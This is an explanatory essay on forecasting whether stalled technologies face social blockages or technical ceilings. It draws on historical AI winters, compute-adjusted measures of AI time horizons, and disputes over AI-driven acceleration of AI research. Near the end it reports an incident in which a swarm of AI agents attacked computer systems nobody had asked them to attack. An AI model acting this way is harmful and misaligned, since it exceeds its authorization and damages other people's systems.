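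This scoring excludes most social blockages and economic limits by design. Under it, nuclear power, supersonic airliners and GM crops would count as successes. Of the four stalls with dated verdicts, only fusion and early gene therapy would count as failures. So most of the failures Kott and Perconti found should be technical, though some weapons may have lacked a buyer willing to pay for a prototype. They called the reasons for the gap between information and physical technologies "far from obvious" and left them for later research.

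Other studies help only a little. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. *Failed technology futures* examines why expectations go wrong and describes seven features that forecasters tend to neglect, but it covers only expectations about how information technology would affect traffic and transport. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Assuming that a stall will continue may therefore be no safer than predicting that it will end.

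Without a record of causes, a forecaster can reasonably start from even odds between social blockage and a technical ceiling. A forecaster who starts from different odds should show how much that choice changes the result. If the signs have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of social blockage, its probability is 75% from even odds, but only 43% if the forecaster first thought it a quarter as likely as a ceiling.

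### Would anyone have read the signs this way at the time?

Knowing that Concorde failed may make the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. In experiments described by Fischhoff (2003) in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, people read about an event, and some were also told an outcome. Those people judged that outcome more likely, even when it was false, and changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. They were largely unaware of the effect. According to *I knew it all along*, a later experiment found that the bias persisted even when people knew about it and were told to avoid it.

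The 1975 result is famous but has not replicated consistently. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat it. One succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants in the relevant study, but the other two failed, including one published in 2025.

Still, the worry applies to the table. Restricting the evidence to documents of the time prevents the crudest mistake, using the failure of the Tu-144 to explain a decision made in 1973, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing the documents that turned out to be right. The 1995 report on gene therapy looks decisive now, but in 1999 readers had to weigh it against confident statements from eminent doctors. A better test would be to give people the files of less familiar stalls with the names and endings removed. Better still, forecasters could score ongoing stalls, such as supersonic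 travel after the proposed repeal, and publish the scores before anyone knows the outcome.

### How much can six cases support?

The signs came from the same six cases that the table scores, so their good fit to those cases doesn't test whether they work elsewhere. The cases are also famous, and two were chosen because their causes were clear. The set leaves out technologies that slowed for two years and then recovered, and technologies that opponents stopped so early that few people have heard of them. Nobody knows how often the signs would raise a false alarm in the kinds of cases left out.

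Six cases would justify only modest confidence in a sign even if it had pointed to the right cause in all of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short run of results, would put its chance of being right next time at (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or seven in eight. With two possible causes, that is a likelihood ratio of 7. No sign here has a perfect record, so a forecaster who gives one a ratio above 5 should have a specific reason.

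### What if several causes act together?

When a stall has both social and technical causes, it makes more sense to compare different mixtures of the two than to choose one. Fairfield and Charman use this approach to explain why presidents broke their promises to protect domestic industry. They suggest five rival explanations: a sincere wish to serve voters, the pursuit of personal gain, and three mixtures of these motives.

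For a stalled technology, the mixtures can be ranges of the blocked share, the part of the loss that rules explain: under a third, between a third and two-thirds, and over two-thirds. Suppose a forecaster starts with the three ranges equally likely, then learns that utilities are also buying few coal plants. The forecaster judges this 60% likely if the blocked share is low, 40% if it is middling and 20% if it is high. Dividing each figure by their total gives new probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. A forecast can use all three, whereas a single verdict of "economic limit" would leave out the 17% chance that rules explain over two-thirds of the loss.

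### Can anyone prove a technical ceiling?

One working example can show that a technology is possible, but proving a ceiling would require ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of yet. Sceptics of ceilings can therefore always reply that the right approach has not had enough money or freedom.

They are logically right, but a forecaster only needs to know how likely a new route is to work within the forecast period. Suppose five routes each have a 20% chance of success in the next decade. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they all depend on the same missing invention, it may be no more than 20%. Fusion in 1985 was closer to the second situation than its variety of machines suggested. Tokamaks, mirrors and lasers confine the plasma differently, but with deuterium and tritium as fuel they all need a wall that can withstand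 the neutrons.

The opposite mistake is to treat one route as the only one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It multiplies ten probabilities, including 60% for inventing the algorithms, 16% for making them cheap enough to run and 70% for avoiding derailment by regulation, and gets 0.4%. The technical estimates are now more than three years old, but the method usefully separates technical, economic and political obstacles. The paper acknowledges the danger of neglecting parallel routes, but argues that its steps are general enough to cover them. The result is very sensitive to that claim, because a 2% chance of success by a route that skips the hardest steps would raise the total about sixfold.

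### Whose explanation should a forecaster believe?

Builders blame regulators, regulators point to safety, and researchers who want larger budgets blame a lack of money. Some of them are right, and ignoring everyone with an interest would discard most expert testimony. It is more useful to ask how likely each person would be to say the same thing if it were false. A reactor manufacturer might blame regulation nine times in ten when regulation is the main cause and eight times in ten when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

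Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve much more weight. Examples are Lidsky's warning about fusion reactors and the gene therapy panel's advice against expanding special programmes in its own field. People sometimes attack their own field out of rivalry or disappointment, so a forecaster should also check whether the critic has a competing project to promote. Lidsky, for example, wanted money to go to other fuels.

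## Were earlier slowdowns in AI technical?

AI researchers speak of two "AI winters", one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, when funding for their field and interest in it fell sharply. The methods criticised in a few hostile reports were mostly struggling before anyone cut the funding. People usually blame the winters on those reports and the officials who believed them, and the reports did do some damage.

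### Machine translation

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a small set of carefully chosen Russian sentences. American agencies, which wanted to read Soviet science, then paid for a decade of research. The early programs looked up words in a large dictionary and used rules to order the translated words. They failed on sentences whose meaning depends on knowledge of the world. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", which readers can understand only if they know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens.

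The agencies asked for an outside review, which the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) delivered in November 1966. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) reviews the committee's evidence. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct the output, which made the process slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. Uncorrected output took readers about twice as long to read as a good human translation. There was also no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. The programs had therefore hit a technical ceiling, and even somewhat better ones might have hit an economic limit.

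Several projects had ended before the committee published its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines*, in 1966. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. The committee also did not want to end all research on language. A letter printed at the front of the report recommends $2.5–3 million a year for basic work in computational linguistics.

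Research continued in Canada, France and Germany. By 1976 a Montreal system was translating weather reports, and the European Commission had adopted Systran, a program the US Air Force already used. These tools were useful, and Hutchins faults ALPAC for ignoring the commercial demand for them. But no country that kept spending solved general translation. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) places the turning point around 1990, when researchers at IBM dropped the grammar rules and chose translations using statistics from large collections of translated text. IBM is an American company, so the breakthrough came from the country that had cut its funding.

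### Perceptrons

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, built in the late 1950s, had one layer of adjustable weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed what such a machine could not do.

The simplest case is "exclusive or", where a unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the unit fires when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. It must not fire when both are off, so *t* ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on, and neither more training nor a faster computer can fix this.

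A second layer of weights removes the problem, but nobody had a reliable way to train one. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the main American groups were stuck on how to train a second layer by the mid-1960s. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried", then applied its single-layer method to antennas and telephone lines, where it worked very well. A team at the Stanford Research Institute switched to robots. Only Rosenblatt's group was still working on it when *Perceptrons* came out.

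Olazaran nevertheless thinks the evidence didn't settle the matter. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered single-layer machines. They dismissed deeper ones on an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be sterile, which turned out to be wrong. Backpropagation, the method that eventually trained deeper networks, starts from the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, whereas Rosenblatt's units were either on or off.

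Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it caught on only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. Very few people worked on neural networks in between, and a better-funded field might well have noticed it sooner. The original stall was technical, but some of the twelve-year delay looks like social blockage.

### Lighthill and the American military

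In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the field. He spent two months on it. His survey appeared the next year in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), together with replies from researchers.

Lighthill's main technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, so each further move that a program looks ahead multiplies the work by about 35. A computer 1,000 times as fast can search only about two moves further, counting each side's move separately. Lighthill found that programs worked only when people had built in detailed knowledge of the particular problem, and that general-purpose problem solvers had always disappointed. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected that Lighthill had misdescribed basic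 research on intelligence as a mere bridge between automation and brain science. That objection was fair, but it concerned how to organise research and did not address the programs' limitations.

British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The United States is an imperfect comparison because American funders were changing course too. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the military to funding research with a direct military use. Congress passed it amid anger over the Vietnam War and the military's hold on universities, so this restriction was clearly social. A colleague of Rosenblatt's blamed it for the loss of his grants, although Olazaran found that officials had also stopped believing in the perceptron.

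The largest American groups were better protected from the cuts. National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* reports that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, did not "diminish much", although DARPA wanted quicker results and moved funds out of robotics. Those universities led the world in the next wave of AI products but did not produce a general problem solver. Britain probably lost its place in the field because of the cuts, while the world lost much less.

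### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next wave was expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of the first, MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Companies bought expert systems in the 1980s to preserve the knowledge of employees who were about to leave. Many users found the systems brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make the rules obsolete. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment warned that overcoming the systems' weaknesses would take "fundamental breakthroughs".

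Federal spending on AI research was rising at the time, from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. DARPA's budget for basic information science fell later, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. So the trouble was again visible before the cuts. Expert systems also remained in use, with more than 12,000 in 1997.

The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the main programming language of AI, collapsed for a different reason. Firms such as Sun Microsystems began to sell cheaper general-purpose workstations. This was an economic limit on one kind of computer, so the fall in Lisp machine sales was not evidence of a scientific failure in AI.

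Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best test of whether a lack of money caused the slowdown. The government wanted computers that would reason by logic, using many processors at once, and it funded the project for its full term. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54 billion ($417 million) between 1982 and 1992. The engineers built working machines with as many as 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the speed gained from parallel processing and the use of logic to design hardware and software together. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, however, calls the result a disastrous failure.

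Both descriptions can be right, because the machines worked as their designers intended but hardly anyone wanted them. Steady funding did not rescue the method. The project is much weaker evidence of how neural networks would have fared with the same money.

### What faster computers and more data could fix

Some of the old obstacles were shortages of computing power. In the late 1970s James and Janet Baker, working at IBM, had a statistical program that recognised continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary. It took about an hour to decode one sentence. If a sentence lasts five seconds, the program was 720 times too slow for real-time use. Computer speed would have to double nine or ten times to close that gap, which would take about 19 years at one doubling every two years. The Bakers' own company, Dragon Systems, launched continuous dictation for ordinary personal computers in 1997,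 close to the date this estimate gives. The match is partly luck, because the new program ran on a far cheaper machine and had a 23,000-word vocabulary. Still, anyone with those figures could have made a decent forecast in 1979.

Neural networks needed a new method first and better resources afterwards. With backpropagation they could learn to read handwritten digits by 1989, but most researchers still preferred other techniques for harder images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips made for video games. It misclassified 15.3% of the test images in that year's ImageNet competition, while the runner-up misclassified 26.2%. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses.)

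The programmer Andrej Karpathy later rebuilt the 1989 digit reader, which had taken three days to train. His laptop trained it in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times as fast. He then added techniques invented since 1989 and cut the errors by about 60% on the same data. Hardware and data made the revival possible, but newer techniques also contributed.

### The walls of 2024 and 2025

Large language models are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. For several years developers improved them by building bigger models and doing more pre-training. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company,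 told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

Sutskever's remark deserved attention because he had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, but he had also just started a company that was looking for another approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall", though he would probably have said so whether or not there was one.

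The reports were good evidence that one method was yielding less, but OpenAI was already using another. Its o1 model, available in preview since September, had learned through trial and error to reason at length before answering. In December OpenAI announced a successor, o3, which scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored about 5%.

The argument returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Marcus called it overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better. GPT-5 did make elementary mistakes and improved only modestly on o3. But o3 had come out only four months earlier, and GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled people 2 hours 17 minutes. This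 task length, called the model's 50% *time horizon*, was up from about an hour and a half for o3, in line with the earlier trend.

Progress did not stop after either claim. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit training by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

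### One method or all of them?

Sutskever described a limit on pre-training, which is much narrower than a limit on language models, let alone on AI. Lighthill was right about the programs of 1972. Minsky and Papert were right about one layer of weights, but their guess about two was wrong. In each case the evidence was about a particular method, and the mistake was to extend it to methods that nobody had tried properly.

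Forecasters shouldn't dismiss every report of a technical ceiling. No one can rule out every route past a ceiling, in AI or any other technology, but a replacement method can take a long time to arrive. Statistical methods for machine translation came more than twenty years after ALPAC, and a widely known way to train neural networks with several layers came 17 years after *Perceptrons*. By contrast, reasoning models were already on sale two months before the November 2024 reports of a slowdown. A forecaster who hears that a method is exhausted should therefore find out whether another one already works, even badly. If one does, the slowdown may be over within a year or two. If none does, a forecast for the next decade should take the ceiling seriously, even if the method that will eventually overcome it already exists but is little known.

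## How can a capability limit be told from a shortage of computing power?

AI progress can slow because developers can't get enough computing power, even when existing methods would still improve with more of it. On a chart of test scores against time, this looks the same as a method reaching its limit. The forecasts differ because more chips would end a shortage but would do little about a capability limit, which is the AI form of a technical ceiling.

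Input-adjusted progress, measured here as growth in time horizon relative to growth in computing power, separates a capability limit from a shortage of computing power. METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.7 doublings a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that OpenAI's computing power for training and experiments grew at nearly the same rate. The horizon therefore doubled about once for each doubling of computing power. The table compares that record with two hypothetical slowdowns.

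| | Compute doublings per year | Horizon doublings per year | Horizon doublings per compute doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Shortage of computing power | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Capability limit | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

Both slowdowns lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 14. But if a forecaster plots the horizon against computing power instead of the date, the bend caused by the shortage disappears and the one caused by the capability limit stays.

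### Why the time horizon should follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to explain why the ratio should hold steady. It starts with what determines the horizon:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much a training method achieves with those operations, so a method that gets the same result with half as many is twice as efficient. F is whatever function converts the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency into a time horizon.

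Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take computing power. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

Here λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For efficiency to grow at a steady percentage rate, efficiency^β has to grow as fast as (experimental compute)^λ. The growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

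If developers divide their computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, efficiency and training compute both grow in step with the total. The steady trends of 2019–2025 then imply that F is a power law, which gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here means an exponential rate, such as doublings per year. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth halves too, so its doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

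Suppose compute growth halves and the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 21. Progress then falls from 1.71 doublings a year to 0.57, a loss of 1.14. Under the rule, slower compute growth accounts for 0.86 of that loss, or three quarters. The other quarter must have another cause, such as a method running out or a test that no longer registers improvement.

The comparison should allow for a delay, because developers take months to turn new chips into better algorithms and finished models. Early in a sudden shortage, models trained before it will still be coming out, so each new operation will seem to achieve more than it used to.

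### How well the rule is supported

Two steady trends can't show that one causes the other. Anything else that grew exponentially over those years, such as spending or the number of researchers, would fit just as well. Wright's law has the same problem when output grows steadily.

To get round this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Most of their 30 data points were horizons inferred from scores on other tests. After they allowed for differences between families and tests, a single slope gave a fit of 0.906, where 1 would be perfect.

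However, the line levelled off at the top, so the largest models did worse than the slope implied, possibly because Llama's developers trained all three sizes on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the fit to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted better, at 0.972, though a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. The evidence is consistent with the theory but not decisive, according to the paper.

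That caution is right, because the test covers only half the model. It holds methods fixed, so it shows what extra training compute does but not whether experimental compute leads to better methods. The levelling also matters for diagnosis, because a capability limit would first appear as diminishing returns to compute.

The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute with unchanged methods would multiply the horizon by 10^0.45, or about 2.8. Over the whole period, the horizon grew roughly tenfold for each tenfold increase in OpenAI's compute, so better methods must account for most of the difference.

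Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information had reported in September 2025. Under those forecasts, the company's computing power grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because agents pass the easier ones before the slowdown starts. With diminishing returns, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

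These dates depend on a spending plan that is now more than a year old. But if compute growth slows around 2028, slower AI progress soon afterwards would be weak evidence of a capability limit, because the model predicts that slowdown even without a limit.

### Testing for a change of pace

Nobody can apply the rule without first establishing that progress has changed pace, which is harder than it sounds. Epoch AI tackled the opposite question in its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up. It used four measures:

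- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one let the slope change once, at the date that best fitted the data. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date.

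A curve that closely matches past data may still forecast badly. The study therefore fitted each curve to only the early data and measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also removed observations to see whether a different curve would perform best.

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the study could show that progress had accelerated but not how fast it was now growing. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best. That result is weak because only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a modest change.

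The estimated speed-up also depends on how the analyst divides the data. In one Epoch AI analysis, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Another Epoch AI analysis compares reasoning and non-reasoning models instead of two periods. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, more than 130% faster than the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

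The same contest would work for a slowdown if some of the curves were changed. Five of the eight can't represent a slowdown and would need replacing with curves that flatten out, some of them towards a maximum. The straight line and the line with one change of slope can stay. The contest should be run twice, once with the date on the horizontal axis and once with the logarithm of computing power. If a flattening curve wins only when plotted against the date, a shortage of computing power is the better explanation. If it wins both times, the forecaster should suspect a capability limit or a fault in the measure.

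There may not be enough data to tell which curve is better. Epoch AI began each comparison with only four or five data points for a curve to fit. A slowdown also takes time to show up in the data. Six months after the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, the horizon is only 26% below the old trend. After two years, it is behind by a factor of 3.3.

The uncertainty about a single model can be much larger than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The slowdown would take more than four years to open a gap as wide as that interval. Combining estimates for several models narrows the range, unless the same tasks bias all the estimates in the same direction.

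### Slowdowns that come from the measurement

A test can make steady progress look like a slowdown simply because nobody can score above 100%. The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index shows how:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 and a model's ability starts equal to the question's difficulty, then rises by one unit every six months. Its chance of answering correctly goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3 while ability rises at a constant pace.

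Analysts can avoid this by adding harder questions, as Epoch AI does when it combines tests of different difficulty. But hard tasks are expensive to make and to time. METR's software tasks were nearly saturated by March 2026, according to Cotra. Few of them were very long, and for many of the long ones METR had to guess how much time a person would need. By November, METR was reporting the problem in the full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

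Even an index with plenty of hard questions has an arbitrary scale. Epoch AI set its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but a rise from 140 to 150 may not represent as much progress as a rise from 130 to 140. The choice of scale can make a slowdown appear or disappear. A time horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight is accelerating when measured in hours but growing steadily when measured in doublings.

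A partial remedy is to measure how much computing power it takes to match a fixed score. If this year's developers can match last year's best model with a third of the operations, that saving is the same whatever units the score is in. But a method might keep needing less computing power to reach old scores while failing to reach new ones. General estimates of algorithmic efficiency are also rough. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it grows about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

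Progress can also move to skills that the tests leave out. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML showed no acceleration because developers had not been training models for its restricted conditions. A forecaster with only that test would have missed the speed-up visible on the other three. Similarly, if developers turned from programming to legal work or reliability over long projects, programming scores could flatten even though the methods for improving models still worked.

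A company that began holding back its strongest models would seem to outsiders to be stalling, because unreleased models don't appear on public charts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how leaving out such models affected estimates for Anthropic. From the public models alone, one could argue that the company had made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. Including unreleased models supported a continuing acceleration and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

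One kind of real slowdown can be mistaken for a capability limit even after adjusting for compute. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, will by then take up a sizeable part of developers' compute. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of a fixed compute budget from 1% to 50%, the compute for it grows fiftyfold, but after that it can at most double.

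Going from tenfold growth a year to threefold would roughly halve the number of doublings per year. If total compute kept growing as fast as ever, progress per unit of compute would fall, as in the bottom row of the table at the start, even though the methods were still improving at about their pre-2024 pace. A forecaster can guard against this mistake by comparing the slowdown with both the long-run trend and the fastest recent years, and by tracking how developers divide their compute.

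### When AI does the research

The compute model assumes that a shortage of research labour, human or AI, does not hold back better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked how much this assumption matters by adding human researchers to the equation, and found that it made little difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

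AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference, because their numbers and skill can grow far faster than a company's staff. Better systems would find better algorithms, which would produce better systems, even with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers call the extreme version of this a software-only singularity. The compute model excludes it by assumption, so the model's forecasts apply only until something like it begins.

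Cotra (2026) works out how much labour it would take to double the pace of progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

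Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten after several months, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. These figures are very uncertain, as Cotra acknowledges, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

AI labour could hide a capability limit from forecasters. If each experiment yields less but AI makes research ten times as fast, the horizon may keep rising in step with compute, and the ratio between them will look normal until the extra labour stops growing. Adjusting for inputs therefore means counting AI labour as well as compute. That labour also needs chips, so a chip shortage would slow research as well as training.

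### Google and Anthropic disagree about the speed-up

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. Both findings can be true because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If AI does a fifth of the work ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 82% as long.

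The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on eleven weeks METR staff spent at the company, interviews with about fifteen employees and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

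Part of the explanation may be that the companies differ. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The two documents also took different approaches: Google asked whether AI had sped up the research process as a whole, whereas METR measured the results first and then tried to work out what had caused them.

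The companies may also have started from different baselines. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread from 2024), points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration might be the same one OpenAI had earlier, with AI researchers playing little part in it. Google already had a record-setting reasoning model in March 2025, according to Epoch AI, so any similar speed-up there may also have come before Anthropic's.

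Computing power is another possible explanation, since METR's finding concerned compute for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Including that increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The argument relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, but it identifies the figure outsiders most need, the amount of compute used for experiments, because the compute model depends on experiments as well as training.

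METR's trend is also based on few models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph in several ways. One version fitted quite well: a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. METR's own estimate of that multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the data.

Readers can't settle these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment from the company and disclosed the redactions, which counts in its favour. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be useful evidence against an approaching limit, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

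Google's position has also shifted. On 29 November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in a few weeks, but incentives could also explain the shift. A company has some reason to play down self-improvement when writing about its own model's risks, while an executive promoting new releases has some reason to emphasize it.

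Anthropic's progress probably sped up, but it is much less certain that AI caused most of the change. The next year or so should help show whether it did. After OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, its trend line stayed roughly straight at the new slope. If Anthropic sped up only because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, its line should do the same. If AI systems doing research are driving the acceleration, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless a shortage of computing power or a capability limit holds it back.

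## Which economic and political brakes act on AI?

AI was still advancing quickly in early December 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed training runs, American towns had voted against data centres, AI shares had fallen, and the US government had tightened its rules on chips. These brakes act on different steps of AI development, so their effects would appear at different times. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

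| Brake | Step it slows | Delay before capability data show it | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint by developers | Training, and using new models for research | Weeks to months | Developers that don't take part |
| Votes against data centres | Construction | One to three years | Sites with permits, and other places |
| Shortages of power and equipment | Construction and fitting out | One to three years | Sites that already have both |
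| Nervous investors | Ordering chips and starting construction | One to two years | Companies that can pay from profits |
| US chip rules | Chinese developers' access to computing power | Six months to a year | Developers outside China |
| Withholding models | Public release | None, but only public data show it | The developer itself |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for it in September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and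 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, but he did not want to stop training.

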